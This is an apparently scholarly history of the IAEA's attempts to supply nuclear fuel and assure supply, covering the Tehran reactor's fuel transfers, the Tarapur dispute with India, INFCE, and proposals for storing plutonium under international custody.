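The transaction, however, showed little about whether the agency could serve as a bank. The agency had acted as a broker, finding a supplier rather than drawing on a stock. Since Canada charged nothing, the transaction did not test whether the agency could match a commercial price. The material was also natural uranium, which needs no enrichment plant and which several countries could supply. Enriched uranium, which three governments had offered to the agency, was much harder to get. Even this simple transfer required what the IAEA called a "rather ad hoc" procedure.

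### Why states bought directly

By October 1956, when the Statute opened for signature, the United States had already negotiated 41 nuclear cooperation agreements with 39 countries, 34 for research reactors and seven for power. The agency did not sign its own agreement for American uranium until two and a half years later.

The American agreements were also more attractive. They generally promised fuel for at least five years, and in November 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission said it was prepared to supply fuel for more than ten. The United States bought the plutonium it recovered from its customers' spent fuel, which lowered the fuel's net cost. The agency could not make similar payments, because it had no profitable use for plutonium.

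In April 1957, before the agency opened, Bechhoefer and Stein warned that states would have little reason to apply to it if a supplier government offered better terms or simpler procedures, and that nearly all feasible projects might end up outside it. They proposed that the great powers hand their bilateral programmes over to the agency or reserve certain types or sizes of reactor for it, but the governments did neither. By the end of 1964 the United States had distributed nuclear material worth about $117.5 million abroad. The agency had signed eight project agreements with seven countries by the following June, according to Willrich. One figure is a value and the other a count, so they do not give market shares, but states clearly preferred to deal directly with supplier governments.

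Better terms cannot fully explain why states bought uranium directly from the United States, because the 1959 agreement removed most of the difference. It promised the agency American uranium for 20 years at domestic prices and allowed the United States to buy back plutonium. States still did not switch to the agency. Most of those interested in a reactor already had an American agreement, and going through the agency meant a project application, a Board decision and an extra party to the contract, for uranium from the same American plants. The agency's advantage was that a single government could not easily refuse a customer on political grounds. This mattered little to countries on good terms with Washington, but it may have mattered more to Finland and Yugoslavia, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc and were among the agency's seven early customers.

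The head start of the bilateral agreements is therefore the strongest explanation. The suppliers' wish for control helps explain why they wanted such agreements. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the president had to find that a cooperation agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security, and the agreement then had to be before a congressional committee for 30 days. With bilateral agreements, American officials could judge each country separately. An agreement with the agency went through this procedure only once, and the Board would then choose the recipients. The newer bilateral agreements also required the partner to return its American material if the two sides could not agree on a role for the agency and either ended the agreement for that reason.

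However, control does not explain why so much of the American offer went unused. The United States had promised 5,000 kg, agreed on how to price it and committed itself for 20 years. It could have obstructed requests, but the agency had few of them, with eight project agreements in eight years.

Demand was low everywhere because nuclear power grew slowly. Willrich wrote in 1966 that nuclear electricity "appears" to have only just reached economic take-off. Until then, most customers wanted research reactors, which need very little fuel. American policy in the late 1950s allowed highly enriched fuel for research reactors with up to 8 kg of uranium-235 in the core. If each of the 34 research agreements had led to one such reactor, fuelled entirely through the agency, the first cores would have taken up to 272 kg, or about 5% of the American offer. Countries also lacked capital and trained engineers.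 Slow growth therefore explains much of why states obtained so little uranium through the agency, but not why they bought most of what they did need directly from the United States.

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, came too late to be a main reason states did not use Article IX. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed its founding treaty in March 1957. Euratom was to have first claim on its members' uncommitted nuclear material and to be their only supplier, which left little room for the agency in some of the most likely markets for power reactors. The U.S. congressional hearing record *Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom* (1959) shows that the terms of an American supply agreement went to Eisenhower in November 1958, six months before the agency had its own agreement. But by then the United States had been signing agreements with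 individual countries for years, including many outside Europe.

Another common explanation, that nobody needed a bank because uranium turned out to be plentiful and cheap, relies heavily on hindsight. States had signed the first 41 American agreements before the IAEA reported in 1959 that world reserves of uranium and thorium were larger than people had believed a few years earlier, and that it saw no danger of a general shortage. Abundant ore also did not help a country that needed enriched uranium and had no enrichment plant. Falling prices should not have favoured direct purchases either, because the 1959 agreements tied the agency's prices to what other customers paid.

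Cold War distrust damaged the pool more as a disarmament measure than as a source of fuel. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), wrote that by 1958 the political and technical climate had changed so much that it was "politically impracticable" to begin some of the agency's main tasks. He had helped to negotiate the Statute and worked at the agency from 1957 to 1981, so his judgement deserves weight. It is also consistent with the Soviet offer of 50 kg, which made large matched deposits impossible. However, an American ally could have asked the agency for American uranium without any help from Moscow, and the Soviet Union could not have blocked the request alone, because it had one of 23 votes on the first Board and no veto.

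Some governments disliked the agency's safeguards. Safeguards took up about half the debates at the 1956 conference, where India led the opposition. India feared that the Board would have permanent power over countries' economic development, especially by controlling the plutonium their reactors produced. Under a compromise, states could keep what they could use in reactors or research but had to deposit the excess with the agency. An American government paper from the late 1950s, since published by the State Department, noted that a number of states seemed averse to accepting agency safeguards or working through the agency at all.

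Countries that bought directly from the United States still had to accept inspection. The American agreements gave US inspectors substantially the same rights of access as the Statute gave the agency's, and Bechhoefer and Stein expected some countries to prefer international inspectors to American ones. A government might still have expected an ally to be more lenient. Until 1963 the Soviet Union made a point of not explicitly requiring safeguards, so countries it supplied could avoid them. In 1957, though, Bechhoefer and Stein doubted that it had offered significant quantities of fissile material to countries it did not control. Dislike of safeguards therefore probably explains some refusals to use the agency, but little of the large American trade.

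Many of the same governments later accepted the agency as an inspector. By June 1965, 13 countries had signed agreements with the United States and the agency under which the agency took over inspecting American-supplied material and equipment. Britain had made similar arrangements with Denmark and Japan. These 15 agreements were almost twice as many as the agency had signed for its own projects.

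## Project and Supply Agreements: research reactor fuel through the IAEA

The states that got fuel through the agency mostly wanted it for research reactors, which supply neutrons for experiments and make isotopes for hospitals but generate no electricity. In the 1960s these reactors often used uranium enriched to 90% or more.

### The agreements behind a transfer

A transfer starts with a government's request, which the Board must approve as an agency "project" under Article XI. Rautenbach reads "project" as covering any kind of help from the agency, so a new load of fuel for an old reactor can qualify.

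The recipient then enters a project agreement, in which it makes the promises that the Statute requires on peaceful use, safeguards and safety. In a supply agreement, the supplier government commits to provide the material. The parties can combine the two in a three-party text called a Project and Supply Agreement. Separate commercial contracts cover matters such as price and delivery. The supplier's own law still applies, so its government must license the export and may keep consent rights, the power to approve what the recipient later does with the material.

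The uranium can become the agency's property on its way to the buyer or pass directly from supplier to buyer. The Tehran Research Reactor, a five-megawatt reactor at the University of Tehran, has received fuel both ways.

### Tehran's first fuel, 1967

The Board approved Iran's request on 21 February 1967. The United Nations (1967) published the two resulting texts in its Treaty Series. One was a project agreement between the agency and Iran, and the other was a supply contract that the US Atomic Energy Commission also signed. Iran was to receive about 5,585 grams of uranium enriched to 93%, in about 31 fuel elements, and 112 grams of plutonium in a neutron source. The last signature came on 7 June.

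Iran had already chosen an American manufacturer. The Commission would release uranium to this company on whatever "terms, charges and licences" it required. The company would make the fuel elements and certify the amount and enrichment of the uranium in them. All three parties had to accept the figures, and if they could not agree, any of them could ask an independent laboratory for a ruling.

At least 60 days before the transfer, Iran had to send the agency a report on the hazards of handling the fuel and running the reactor. The fuel could not move until the agency accepted the safety measures.

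Iran then had to hire a carrier, pay for the transport and take possession of the fuel at an American port on the agency's behalf. It gave the Commission a receipt in the agency's name and gave the agency a second receipt in Iran's name. The agency never handled the fuel. Ownership passed to the agency when the fuel left American jurisdiction, and then "immediately and automatically" to Iran.

The money did go through the agency, which billed Iran and paid the Commission. At the contract's prices of $11.188 per gram for the uranium and $43 per gram for the plutonium, the order came to about $67,000. If American prices rose before delivery, Iran could have the agency cancel the contract without penalty. The United States had also offered to give the agency up to $50,000 worth of material a year, and the Commission decided how much of this gift, if any, went to Iran. The IAEA's *Materials Delivered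 by Member States* (1975) records that the fuel changed hands in September 1967, partly as a gift and partly as a sale. If Iran received the full year's allowance, it paid about a quarter of the price.

In return, Iran promised not to use the reactor, the fuel or any plutonium they produced to further "any military purpose". The agency would keep an inventory of all this material, and Iran could move it only to places where the agency had arranged to apply safeguards. If Iran broke the agreement and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board could use its powers under Article XII of the Statute, which include demanding the material back.

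Iran already had a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and in December 1964 the two governments had signed a safeguards agreement with the agency. Iran therefore did not need the 1967 project agreement to get American uranium or to bring in inspectors. The project agreement suspended its own safeguards wherever the 1964 ones applied.

The arrangement had a large gap as a fuel assurance because the supply contract covered a single delivery, and neither document obliged the United States or the agency to provide more when that fuel ran out.

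### Argentina refuels the reactor

After the 1979 revolution, Iran could no longer count on the United States for fuel, so it asked the agency to help it obtain some from Argentina. The Board approved the request on 26 September 1988. Iran, Argentina and the agency signed the IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement of 9 December 1988* (1990), and Iran and the agency amended their earlier project agreement in the United Nations' *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government of Iran* (1990).

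| | 1967 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | United States | Argentina |
| Uranium in the fuel | About 5.6 kg at 93% | 115.8 kg at about 19.9% |
| Uranium-235 content | About 5.2 kg | About 23 kg |
| Fuel elements | About 31 | 80, including 12 control elements and 3 with instruments |
| The agency's part in the sale | Billed Iran, paid the supplier and briefly owned the fuel | Asked Argentina to permit the export and took no financial responsibility |
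| Iran's pledge | No use that furthers any military purpose | The same, and no nuclear explosive of any kind |
| Safeguards | Under the project agreement or the 1964 agreement | Under Iran's NPT safeguards agreement |

Under the wider pledge, Iran could not argue that a nuclear explosion to dig a canal, for example, was a peaceful use. Iran also agreed to tell Argentina, on request, how much of the material it held. The supply agreement lasts as long as any of the material is in Iran and still usable.

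The agency did less in this sale than in 1967. Price and delivery were left to Iran and the Argentine manufacturer, and the agency no longer needed a project agreement to inspect the fuel because Iran's NPT safeguards had been in force since May 1974. The agency did help with the engineering. The reactor needed a new safety analysis before it could switch to low-enriched fuel, so the IAEA project plan *Core Conversion of Research Reactor* budgeted $27,900 in 1988 for an expert and training.

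The conversion reduced one danger and left another. The 1967 uranium was already weapons-grade, but there was too little of it for a bomb. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, puts a bomb's worth at 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, more than four times the American delivery. Nobody could make a practical weapon directly from the Argentine fuel, but there was much more of it. By the mass balance for enrichment, with tails at the natural concentration, unused fuel containing 115.8 kg of uranium at 19.9% could yield

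115.8 × (0.199 − 0.00711) / (0.90 − 0.00711) ≈ 24.9 kg

of 90% uranium, almost exactly one bomb's worth. Iran would first have had to turn the fuel back into uranium hexafluoride and then enrich it, and in 1988 it had no enrichment plant. Low-enriched fuel was a sensible safeguard for as long as that remained true.

The reactor uses about 5 to 7 kg of this uranium a year, according to Davenport, so the Argentine supply would last roughly 17 to 23 years. In 2009 Iran again asked the agency for fuel, which led to a proposal for a fuel swap that failed. Russia later supplied some fuel, and by May 2025 Iran had 45.5 kg in finished fuel assemblies, enough for seven or eight years.

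Safeguards at the site have a mixed record. In 2003 Iran admitted that it had separated plutonium there in undeclared experiments. Inspectors did visit in December 2025, when Iran was still keeping them out of the enrichment sites bombed that June. Iran may have let them in more because the reactor had not been bombed than because of anything in its agreements.

### Other customers

The IAEA's *Information Circulars* (1989), an index of its documents, lists project agreements with 23 states. The terms varied widely, as a selection from the delivery records shows.

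| Recipient | Supplier | Date | Uranium-235 | Enrichment | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | United States | 1961 and 1964 | 100 kg | 3% | Lease; all but about 2 kg went back |
| Finland | United States | February 1962 | 2.5 kg | 20% | Gift |
| Finland | Soviet Union | March 1964 | 3.0 kg | 10% | Sale |
| Pakistan | United States | April 1965 | 5.2 kg | 90% | Part gift, part sale |
| Mexico | United States | October 1968 | 3.3 kg | 20% | Gift |
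| Chile | United States | September 1972 | 9.6 kg | 93% | Part gift, part lease |

Pakistan's agreement has had more lasting legal importance than Iran's. For most of the 23 states, NPT safeguards replaced those in the project agreements. Pakistan never joined the treaty, so the IAEA's right to inspect the fuel still rests on the promises Pakistan made to get it.

Chile later made the same conversion as Iran. In May 2006 its RECH-1 reactor began running on a full core of 32 low-enriched fuel elements, after Chile had learned to make such fuel itself. This gave Chile some independence from foreign suppliers without the risks of an enrichment plant, though it still needed enriched uranium for the fuel.

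Mexico went further than research reactors. In 1974 it arranged American enrichment for its first nuclear power station, Laguna Verde, through the agency.

The early deliveries were all much smaller than a power station would need. The first 49 entries for enriched uranium in the IAEA's table, from 1961 to 1971, total about 152 kg of uranium-235. Norway leased 100 kg of this and returned nearly all of it, so recipients kept about 54 kg, or roughly 1% of what the United States alone had offered the agency. Many of the entries are samples of a few grams, some for the agency itself.

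Direct trade was far larger. Iran's contract price was equivalent to about $12 per gram of uranium-235. At that price, all 152 kg would have been worth about $1.8 million over ten years, and this estimate is too high because uranium of lower enrichment cost less. By the end of 1964, the United States had distributed $117.5 million worth of nuclear material abroad.

World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports that 71 research reactors have switched to low-enriched fuel since 1978 and that work supported by the agency has removed almost 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium from such sites. Most of that uranium had probably reached them without the agency's involvement.

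### Did the agency make a difference?

On a sceptical reading, the agency simply passed on decisions that supplier governments had already made. The Tehran contract fits this reading well, since the Atomic Energy Commission set the terms, issued the licences and decided on the gift, while the agency forwarded invoices and owned the fuel for an instant.

The United States had leased uranium to Argentina, Greece and Turkey, and the fuel was already in those countries when the IAEA became involved. Ownership then passed from the United States through the agency to each government as a gift, and no uranium had to move. Uruguay signed a three-party contract in 1965 to lease its fuel, according to the United Nations Treaty Series, but the IAEA recorded the uranium as a gift when it changed hands in January 1969. The chance of free uranium probably explains much of the agency's business, perhaps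 including Iran's decision to go through the agency in 1967.

A more favourable reading is that the agency's name made some deals acceptable that two governments would have found awkward to make directly with each other. Finland, outside both Cold War blocs, took American uranium in 1962 and Soviet uranium in 1964, both through the agency.

Mexico is the strongest example. It brought the agency into a study of a nuclear power and desalination plant with the United States in 1965, then into the supply of its research reactor fuel, and finally into the Laguna Verde power plant. For decades it bought from the United States under an agreement between the United States and the agency, and it avoided signing its own nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington until 2018.

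The Argentine sale is harder to judge. The agency did not own the fuel, pay for it or need a new agreement to inspect it. Its main contribution was the Board's approval, which Argentina could cite if anyone objected to its selling nuclear fuel to Iran. But the reactor was already an agency project, and amending the existing agreement may simply have been the obvious procedure.

The favourable reading therefore explains some of the customers, and Mexico's case shows that the benefit could be substantial. But the supplier was willing to sell in all of these cases, so none of them shows the agency obtaining fuel from a government that wanted to refuse, as a fuel assurance would require. The American agreement to supply the agency outlasted the Iranian revolution, but when Iran needed fuel for an American reactor that the Board had approved, it had to find another seller.

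## Supply guarantees after India's 1974 nuclear test

Iran lost its American supplier because of its revolution. Many other buyers of nuclear fuel had begun to doubt their suppliers several years earlier, including some that had done nothing to provoke a cut-off.

### How supply became doubtful

The supply problem began with a shortage of enrichment capacity. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission dominated the enrichment market outside the Soviet bloc. Customers rushed to sign long-term contracts, and by the summer of 1974 the Commission had promised everything its plants could produce. It stopped taking new orders and made some existing contracts conditional. Brazil, one of the customers whose supply was now uncertain, turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to sell it reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

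On 18 May 1974, shortly before the order book closed, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor used American heavy water, which slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes but had not agreed to inspections, and it called the explosion peaceful. The United States had warned India in writing four years earlier that it did not consider nuclear explosions a peaceful use.

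Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London in 1975 to agree on common export rules. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under their guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, a buyer had to accept safeguards on what it imported, forgo nuclear explosives and obtain consent before re-exporting sensitive items. Suppliers were to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Developing countries did not take part in these meetings and saw the group as a cartel that was rewriting Article IV of the NPT.

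In January 1977 Canada went further on its own and stopped uranium shipments to Japan and the Euratom countries until they accepted tighter conditions. Japan and most Euratom members belonged to the NPT, so joining the treaty evidently did not protect a customer from new demands.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 turned such demands into law. A state without nuclear weapons could receive American fuel only if it had "full-scope" safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, including plants it had built itself. The rule covered existing contracts as well as new ones, after a grace period of up to two years. The president could grant exceptions, which Congress could overturn.

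### The fuel authority in the 1978 Act

In the same Act, Congress promised reliable fuel to states that met the law's conditions. It told the president to negotiate with other governments over an International Nuclear Fuel Authority. He also had six months to propose an interim stockpile of low-enriched uranium, enough to generate up to 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, roughly the annual output of a hundred large reactors. At the modern figure of 22.6 tonnes per reactor, this would take more than 2,000 tonnes.

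To qualify, a state without nuclear weapons had to accept full-scope safeguards, make no nuclear explosives and set up no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under its own control. It also had to place any such plants it already had under international auspices. Later fuel offers came with much the same conditions.

Neither the authority nor the stockpile was created. The authority required contributions from other suppliers, customers' agreement to give up plants, and approval by Congress. The cut-off took effect automatically, without anyone's agreement, so customers faced the new conditions without the guarantee meant to make them acceptable.

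### The promise to fuel Tarapur

India had two American power reactors at Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay. They needed enriched uranium, which India could not produce. India's other nuclear power stations ran on natural uranium, for which the country had enough capacity of its own, as Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in July 1982.

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's nuclear power plant at Tarapur. Henry Smyth, one of the negotiators, told Congress that the commitment would last 25 years, but both governments later treated it as running for 30, until 1993. India agreed to use only American fuel at Tarapur, accept safeguards on it and use it solely for peaceful purposes. The United States interpreted the agreement as also requiring its consent before India could reprocess the spent fuel.

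The U.S. Congress' *International Agreements for Cooperation*, the record of a hearing held that September, shows that India had resisted inspection. Its negotiators thought safeguards on imported equipment were unfair because rich countries could avoid them by building their own equipment. India would let the IAEA take over the inspections only once other American customers had widely accepted the agency's safeguards, which it did in 1971. The agency had no part in supplying the fuel, so it had no duty to find more if the United States stopped supplying it.

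After the 1974 test, Washington obtained a further commitment from India to use the fuel only for the power station's needs, which ruled out explosives of any kind. By 1980 the United States had delivered more than 200 tons. The State Department told the Senate that India had not reprocessed any of it and had met its other obligations under the agreement, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980).

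Deliveries to Tarapur had been slowing since 1975, when the United States changed its licensing procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent body that had taken over export licensing, declined to approve the first Tarapur shipment it considered under the 1978 Act. President Carter authorised the shipment himself, and the House of Representatives voted 227 to 181 against stopping him. The Commission approved another shipment in March 1979 over the objections of two members.

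### The fight over the last shipments

Two more applications, for a total of 39.7 tonnes of fuel, were still pending when the grace period ended on 10 March 1980. India had not accepted full-scope safeguards. The Act required them even for an early application if its first export "would occur" after that date. The State Department interpreted this as the planned date of export. Both applications had specified earlier dates, and the US government had caused the delay.

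The Commission's general counsel called this position indefensible. Bickwit (1980), in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*, argued that Congress had wanted a definite cut-off and gave South Africa as an example. A 1975 application to export highly enriched uranium there was still pending, and on the State Department's reading, officials could approve it without asking South Africa for full-scope safeguards.

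All five commissioners concluded in May that they could not license the fuel for India, though they did not advise the president to refuse it. Carter authorised both shipments on 19 June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that withholding them would set back non-proliferation and might allow India to claim that the United States had broken the agreement, and so to reprocess the fuel it already had. He also wanted good relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

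Opponents replied that an exception for India would make the law unenforceable. Senator John Glenn, one of its main sponsors, told the U.S. Senate hearing that refusing any other country afterwards would be extremely difficult. Henry Rowen of Stanford University described the spent fuel at Tarapur as a kind of hostage. It contained over 1,000 kg of plutonium, and India maintained that its promises about this material would lapse if deliveries stopped. Rowen called this blackmail. He added that continuing deliveries would only delay the problem, because India also claimed that it could do as it liked with the plutonium after 1993.

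Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, accepted much of this description but drew the opposite conclusion. As long as fuel arrived, India was still bound by its promises and the two governments could keep talking. A cut-off might end inspections at Tarapur, lead India to run the reactors on recycled plutonium and bring in the Soviet Union as supplier. It would also encourage people in other countries who wanted a complete fuel industry of their own.

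The House rejected the shipments by 298 votes to 98, but both chambers had to object to stop them. The Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46 after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Only one of the two shipments arrived.

Christopher's argument shows a flaw in the 1963 bargain as a means of control. The United States could use its leverage only by stopping deliveries, which would endanger the inspections and consent rights it most wanted to keep. India's threat to end inspections was useful only as long as India did not carry it out, since doing so would have frightened off other suppliers as well.

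### Other suppliers take over

In April 1981 American officials told an Indian delegation that they could offer no hope of further fuel and suggested ending the 1963 agreement amicably. India preferred to keep it. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply Tarapur under the agreement, leaving its other terms unchanged.

The change of supplier did not settle the disputes about those terms. In the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), P. V. Narasimha Rao, the foreign minister, explained that the French did not object to India's reprocessing the fuel but wanted some form of safeguards to continue after 1993. He refused, saying that India had rejected the same demand from Washington. The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals* (1982) reports that France agreed to supply the fuel in November 1982, hours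 before President Mitterrand arrived in India to discuss arms and trade. The first French uranium arrived in May 1983.

The Tarapur station had been running below capacity to save fuel. In October 1982, one member of parliament put its output at 40 to 50% of capacity. The broken fuel guarantee was pushing India towards reprocessing. India had tested its own alternative fuel, and American officials expected it to use plutonium recovered from Tarapur's spent fuel if deliveries ended.

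Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France would stop supplying uranium to India when their arrangement expired that October. By then France had begun to require full-scope safeguards, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted the same condition in 1992. China supplied the next fuel, and Russia made later deliveries despite objections from other members of the group. In September 2008 the group exempted India from some of its guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the United States agreed in 2010 on procedures for India to reprocess American-origin fuel in two new plants, which India had not yet built.

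### Who was in the right?

Rao set out India's case to the lower house in the Lok Sabha's *Calling Attention to Matter of Urgent Public Importance* (1981). He argued that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty because both governments had completed their constitutional procedures, and that a law the US Congress passed in 1978 could not change it retroactively. He called safeguards on India's other plants an "extraneous" consideration and said some deliveries had been so late that the delays almost amounted to default.

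The best American reply relied on the contract that put the agreement into effect, which India had signed in 1966 and accepted an amendment to in 1971. Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, the two commissioners who objected to the 1979 shipment, made this argument in separate views filed with Bickwit's memorandum. The contract required India to comply with American law, including later changes in law and policy on the ownership and supply of nuclear material. The 1971 amendment also made India responsible for obtaining the necessary licences. The United States did not have to deliver until India met the conditions for a licence.

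A second argument was that India was already in breach of its own obligations. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief written about 1984, cited India's announcement that it would ignore the restrictions on plutonium after 1993. It argued that the United States could therefore suspend deliveries through France, which was acting as its delegate, until India gave assurances.

India had the stronger case on the cut-off itself. Under a general rule of international law, a government cannot use its own legislation to excuse failing to perform a treaty. The contract clause weakens India's position, but only a broad reading turns a buyer's duty to follow supply rules into a duty to open unrelated plants to inspectors. If the clause did allow this, the United States had promised little more than to supply fuel for as long as Congress wished. The argument about 1993 was also irrelevant to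 the original refusal, which American officials explained by citing their domestic law.

India had a weaker case for claiming that a cut-off would free it from restrictions on fuel it had already received. It had accepted that fuel on condition that it would use it peacefully and under inspection, and the United States had met its own obligations for those deliveries. No court ever ruled on these questions. When a member of parliament suggested going to the International Court of Justice, Rao replied that the government did not want to go to court and only wanted to know whether the agreement would survive.

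### The fuel cycle evaluation of 1977 to 1980

During the Tarapur dispute, governments were studying supply guarantees together in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE). Carter had decided in 1977 to put off commercial reprocessing in the United States and wanted other countries to do the same. Western Europe and Japan had already invested in reprocessing, partly to reduce their dependence on imported uranium. INFCE offered both sides a way to postpone their disagreement.

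The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation opened in Washington in October 1977, where Carter spoke in favour of an international fuel bank, and ended in Vienna in February 1980. More than sixty countries took part, including India and others outside the NPT. They divided the work among eight groups. Two estimated the supply of uranium and enrichment, and a third studied how to assure long-term supply. Another four each took one topic: reprocessing, breeder reactors (which make more plutonium than they consume), spent fuel, and waste. The last looked at alternative reactors and fuels.

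The group on assurance of supply concluded that a competitive market with several suppliers protected buyers best. It thought the greatest danger was governments changing their export conditions after a contract was signed, and it recommended common conditions and an agreed way to revise them. For emergencies, it considered a network of suppliers that would pledge to cover for one another, and a bank with its own stock. A network would cost little in normal times but would depend on governments keeping their pledges in a crisis. A bank could deliver from stock, but somebody would have to pay for the uranium and decide who qualified.

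These findings were sensible but not binding, because the participants had agreed at the outset that INFCE was a technical study and not a negotiation. This allowed India and the United States to take part in the same study, but it also let each government accept only the conclusions it liked. The evaluation did not find a fuel cycle that would prevent proliferation by technical means, so Carter did not get the consensus he wanted against reprocessing. Only governments could give up the power to change export conditions unilaterally, which the experts had identified as a problem.

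### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

The IAEA's Board of Governors set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply in June 1980 to pursue the question, alongside separate talks on storing surplus plutonium. Its mandate combined the aims of both camps. The committee was to advise on making supply "more predictable and long-term", but "in accordance with mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". It was also to consider what the agency should do.

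About fifty states attended and agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. One working group drafted principles for nuclear cooperation, and another worked on emergency and back-up mechanisms. By April 1982 the second group had a paper from Yugoslavia outlining a possible mechanism and one from the agency's secretariat describing four. The committee planned to turn next to revising existing agreements. It reported "good prospects" for a consensus on principles, according to the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982).

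Delegates never reached consensus, though they made more headway on the narrower, practical questions. For a back-up mechanism, they had to define an interruption and decide who could ask for help. For a procedure to revise agreements, they had to decide whether deliveries would continue while governments negotiated. But the answers depended on the principles. If a supplier stopped deliveries because a customer refused full-scope safeguards, developing countries would call it an interruption, while the supplier would say that the customer had made itself ineligible.

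The main suppliers wanted buyers to accept non-proliferation conditions before receiving any supply guarantee. India's test had shown how a promise of peaceful use could fail. If inspections covered only imported material, a state could still develop weapons in its other plants. Foreign fuel would keep its power stations running and let it save its own uranium and money for the weapons. An unconditional guarantee would have obliged suppliers to keep assisting such a state, which few parliaments would have accepted. States that had joined the NPT and accepted inspections at all their nuclear plants could also reasonably ask why a country that had done neither should get fuel on the same terms.

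Developing countries wanted predictable supply without discrimination. Their best argument, which did not depend on defending India's test, was that suppliers could change the rules. A reactor runs for decades, and its owner cannot easily switch to another type of fuel when a foreign parliament passes a new law. Canada had halted shipments even to members of the NPT. If suppliers could keep adding conditions, customers could not secure their supply by following the rules, and a cautious government would be right to build its own fuel plants. The nuclear-weapon states also did not have to accept the inspections they demanded of others.

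One possible compromise was for suppliers to set strict conditions when they signed a contract and then keep to them for its duration. This would have protected future customers fairly well. But it would have required the United States to give up the power it had used in 1978, and countries outside the NPT to accept inspections they had always refused. Since the committee worked by consensus, either side could block the compromise. In 1987 the committee suspended its work without an agreement.

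A United Nations conference reached the same impasse that year. The General Assembly had planned the conference, on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, for 1983, and the committee had hoped to give it a finished text. After repeated delays, the conference met in Geneva for three weeks in the spring of 1987. Delegates discussed nuclear power, medicine and agriculture at length but could not agree on principles for cooperation, largely for the same reasons as in Vienna.

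### Did plentiful fuel remove the pressure to agree?

The shortage that had led the United States to stop taking new orders in 1974 did not last. Utilities cancelled or delayed reactors. According to the IAEA, forecasts of nuclear growth in the industrial countries of the OECD fell in 1980 to 30% below those given to INFCE the year before. New European enrichment plants were starting up, and the Soviet Union was selling enrichment to Western utilities. The price of uranium fell by more than half between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. Buyers who had struggled to get a contract in 1974 could now choose among sellers, as the INFCE group had recommended.

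Japan and the West European countries had been the customers with the most influence over the United States. By the 1980s they could protect themselves with several contracts and a stockpile, so they surely had little reason to press Washington for an international guarantee. Suppliers with unsold fuel had even less reason to finance a bank that might compete with them.

But the glut cannot explain the disagreement. The two camps had taken their positions earlier, when forecasts were high and oil was expensive. Oil prices rose by 180% in the five years to 1980, yet the threat of an energy shortage did not persuade the United States to exempt India or India to accept full-scope safeguards. The committee was still optimistic in 1982, after the market had turned.

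Plentiful fuel also did little for countries that suppliers refused on political grounds. India had to find a government willing to sell, and did so through diplomacy with France. Countries that could buy freely no longer needed a guarantee, so those still asking for one were increasingly the countries suppliers least wanted to give it to.

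## The plan to store surplus plutonium under IAEA custody

The Committee on Assurances of Supply dealt with reactor fuel. Another group of experts met in Vienna from 1978 to 1982 and tried to design a system for storing the plutonium that reactors produce. Governments would leave plutonium they did not currently need in stores under IAEA control and withdraw it for civilian use.

### An unused power in the Statute

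Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA Statute, the 1956 compromise on surplus plutonium, already provided for something similar. The agency can approve how a state reprocesses spent fuel, to make sure the method does not lend itself to diversion. It can require the state to use the recovered plutonium and other fissile material only for peaceful purposes under safeguards, for research or in reactors "existing or under construction" that the state names. It can also require the state to deposit whatever it does not need for these uses, "in order to prevent stockpiling". If the state later asks for the material back for a permitted use, the agency must return it "promptly".

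These powers apply only to agency projects and to other arrangements whose parties have asked for safeguards, and only "to the extent relevant" to each one. On the traditional reading, the agency needs a state's express agreement before it can demand a deposit. *The Other Fissile Material* (2018), published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that no agreement has ever given the agency this authority and that the agency has never tried to use it. The paper argues that the founders intended more, because the Statute describes deposit as both a right and a responsibility of the agency.

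### What officials feared in the 1970s

In the 1970s many governments expected plutonium to become an ordinary fuel. Breeder reactors would run on it, and existing reactors could burn it mixed with uranium as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. Both uses require reprocessing. Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, cites a 1977 forecast by the OECD's nuclear agency that 46 countries outside the centrally planned economies would have commercial reprocessing plants by 1990, many of them small.

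Reprocessing plants could start up well before the reactors meant to use the plutonium they separated. *International Plutonium Management*, a 1977 article in the IAEA's bulletin, predicted a steadily growing surplus of separated plutonium for the rest of the century and acknowledged that safeguards would not prevent it. Inspectors account for plutonium carefully, but the rules do not limit how much a state may produce or keep.

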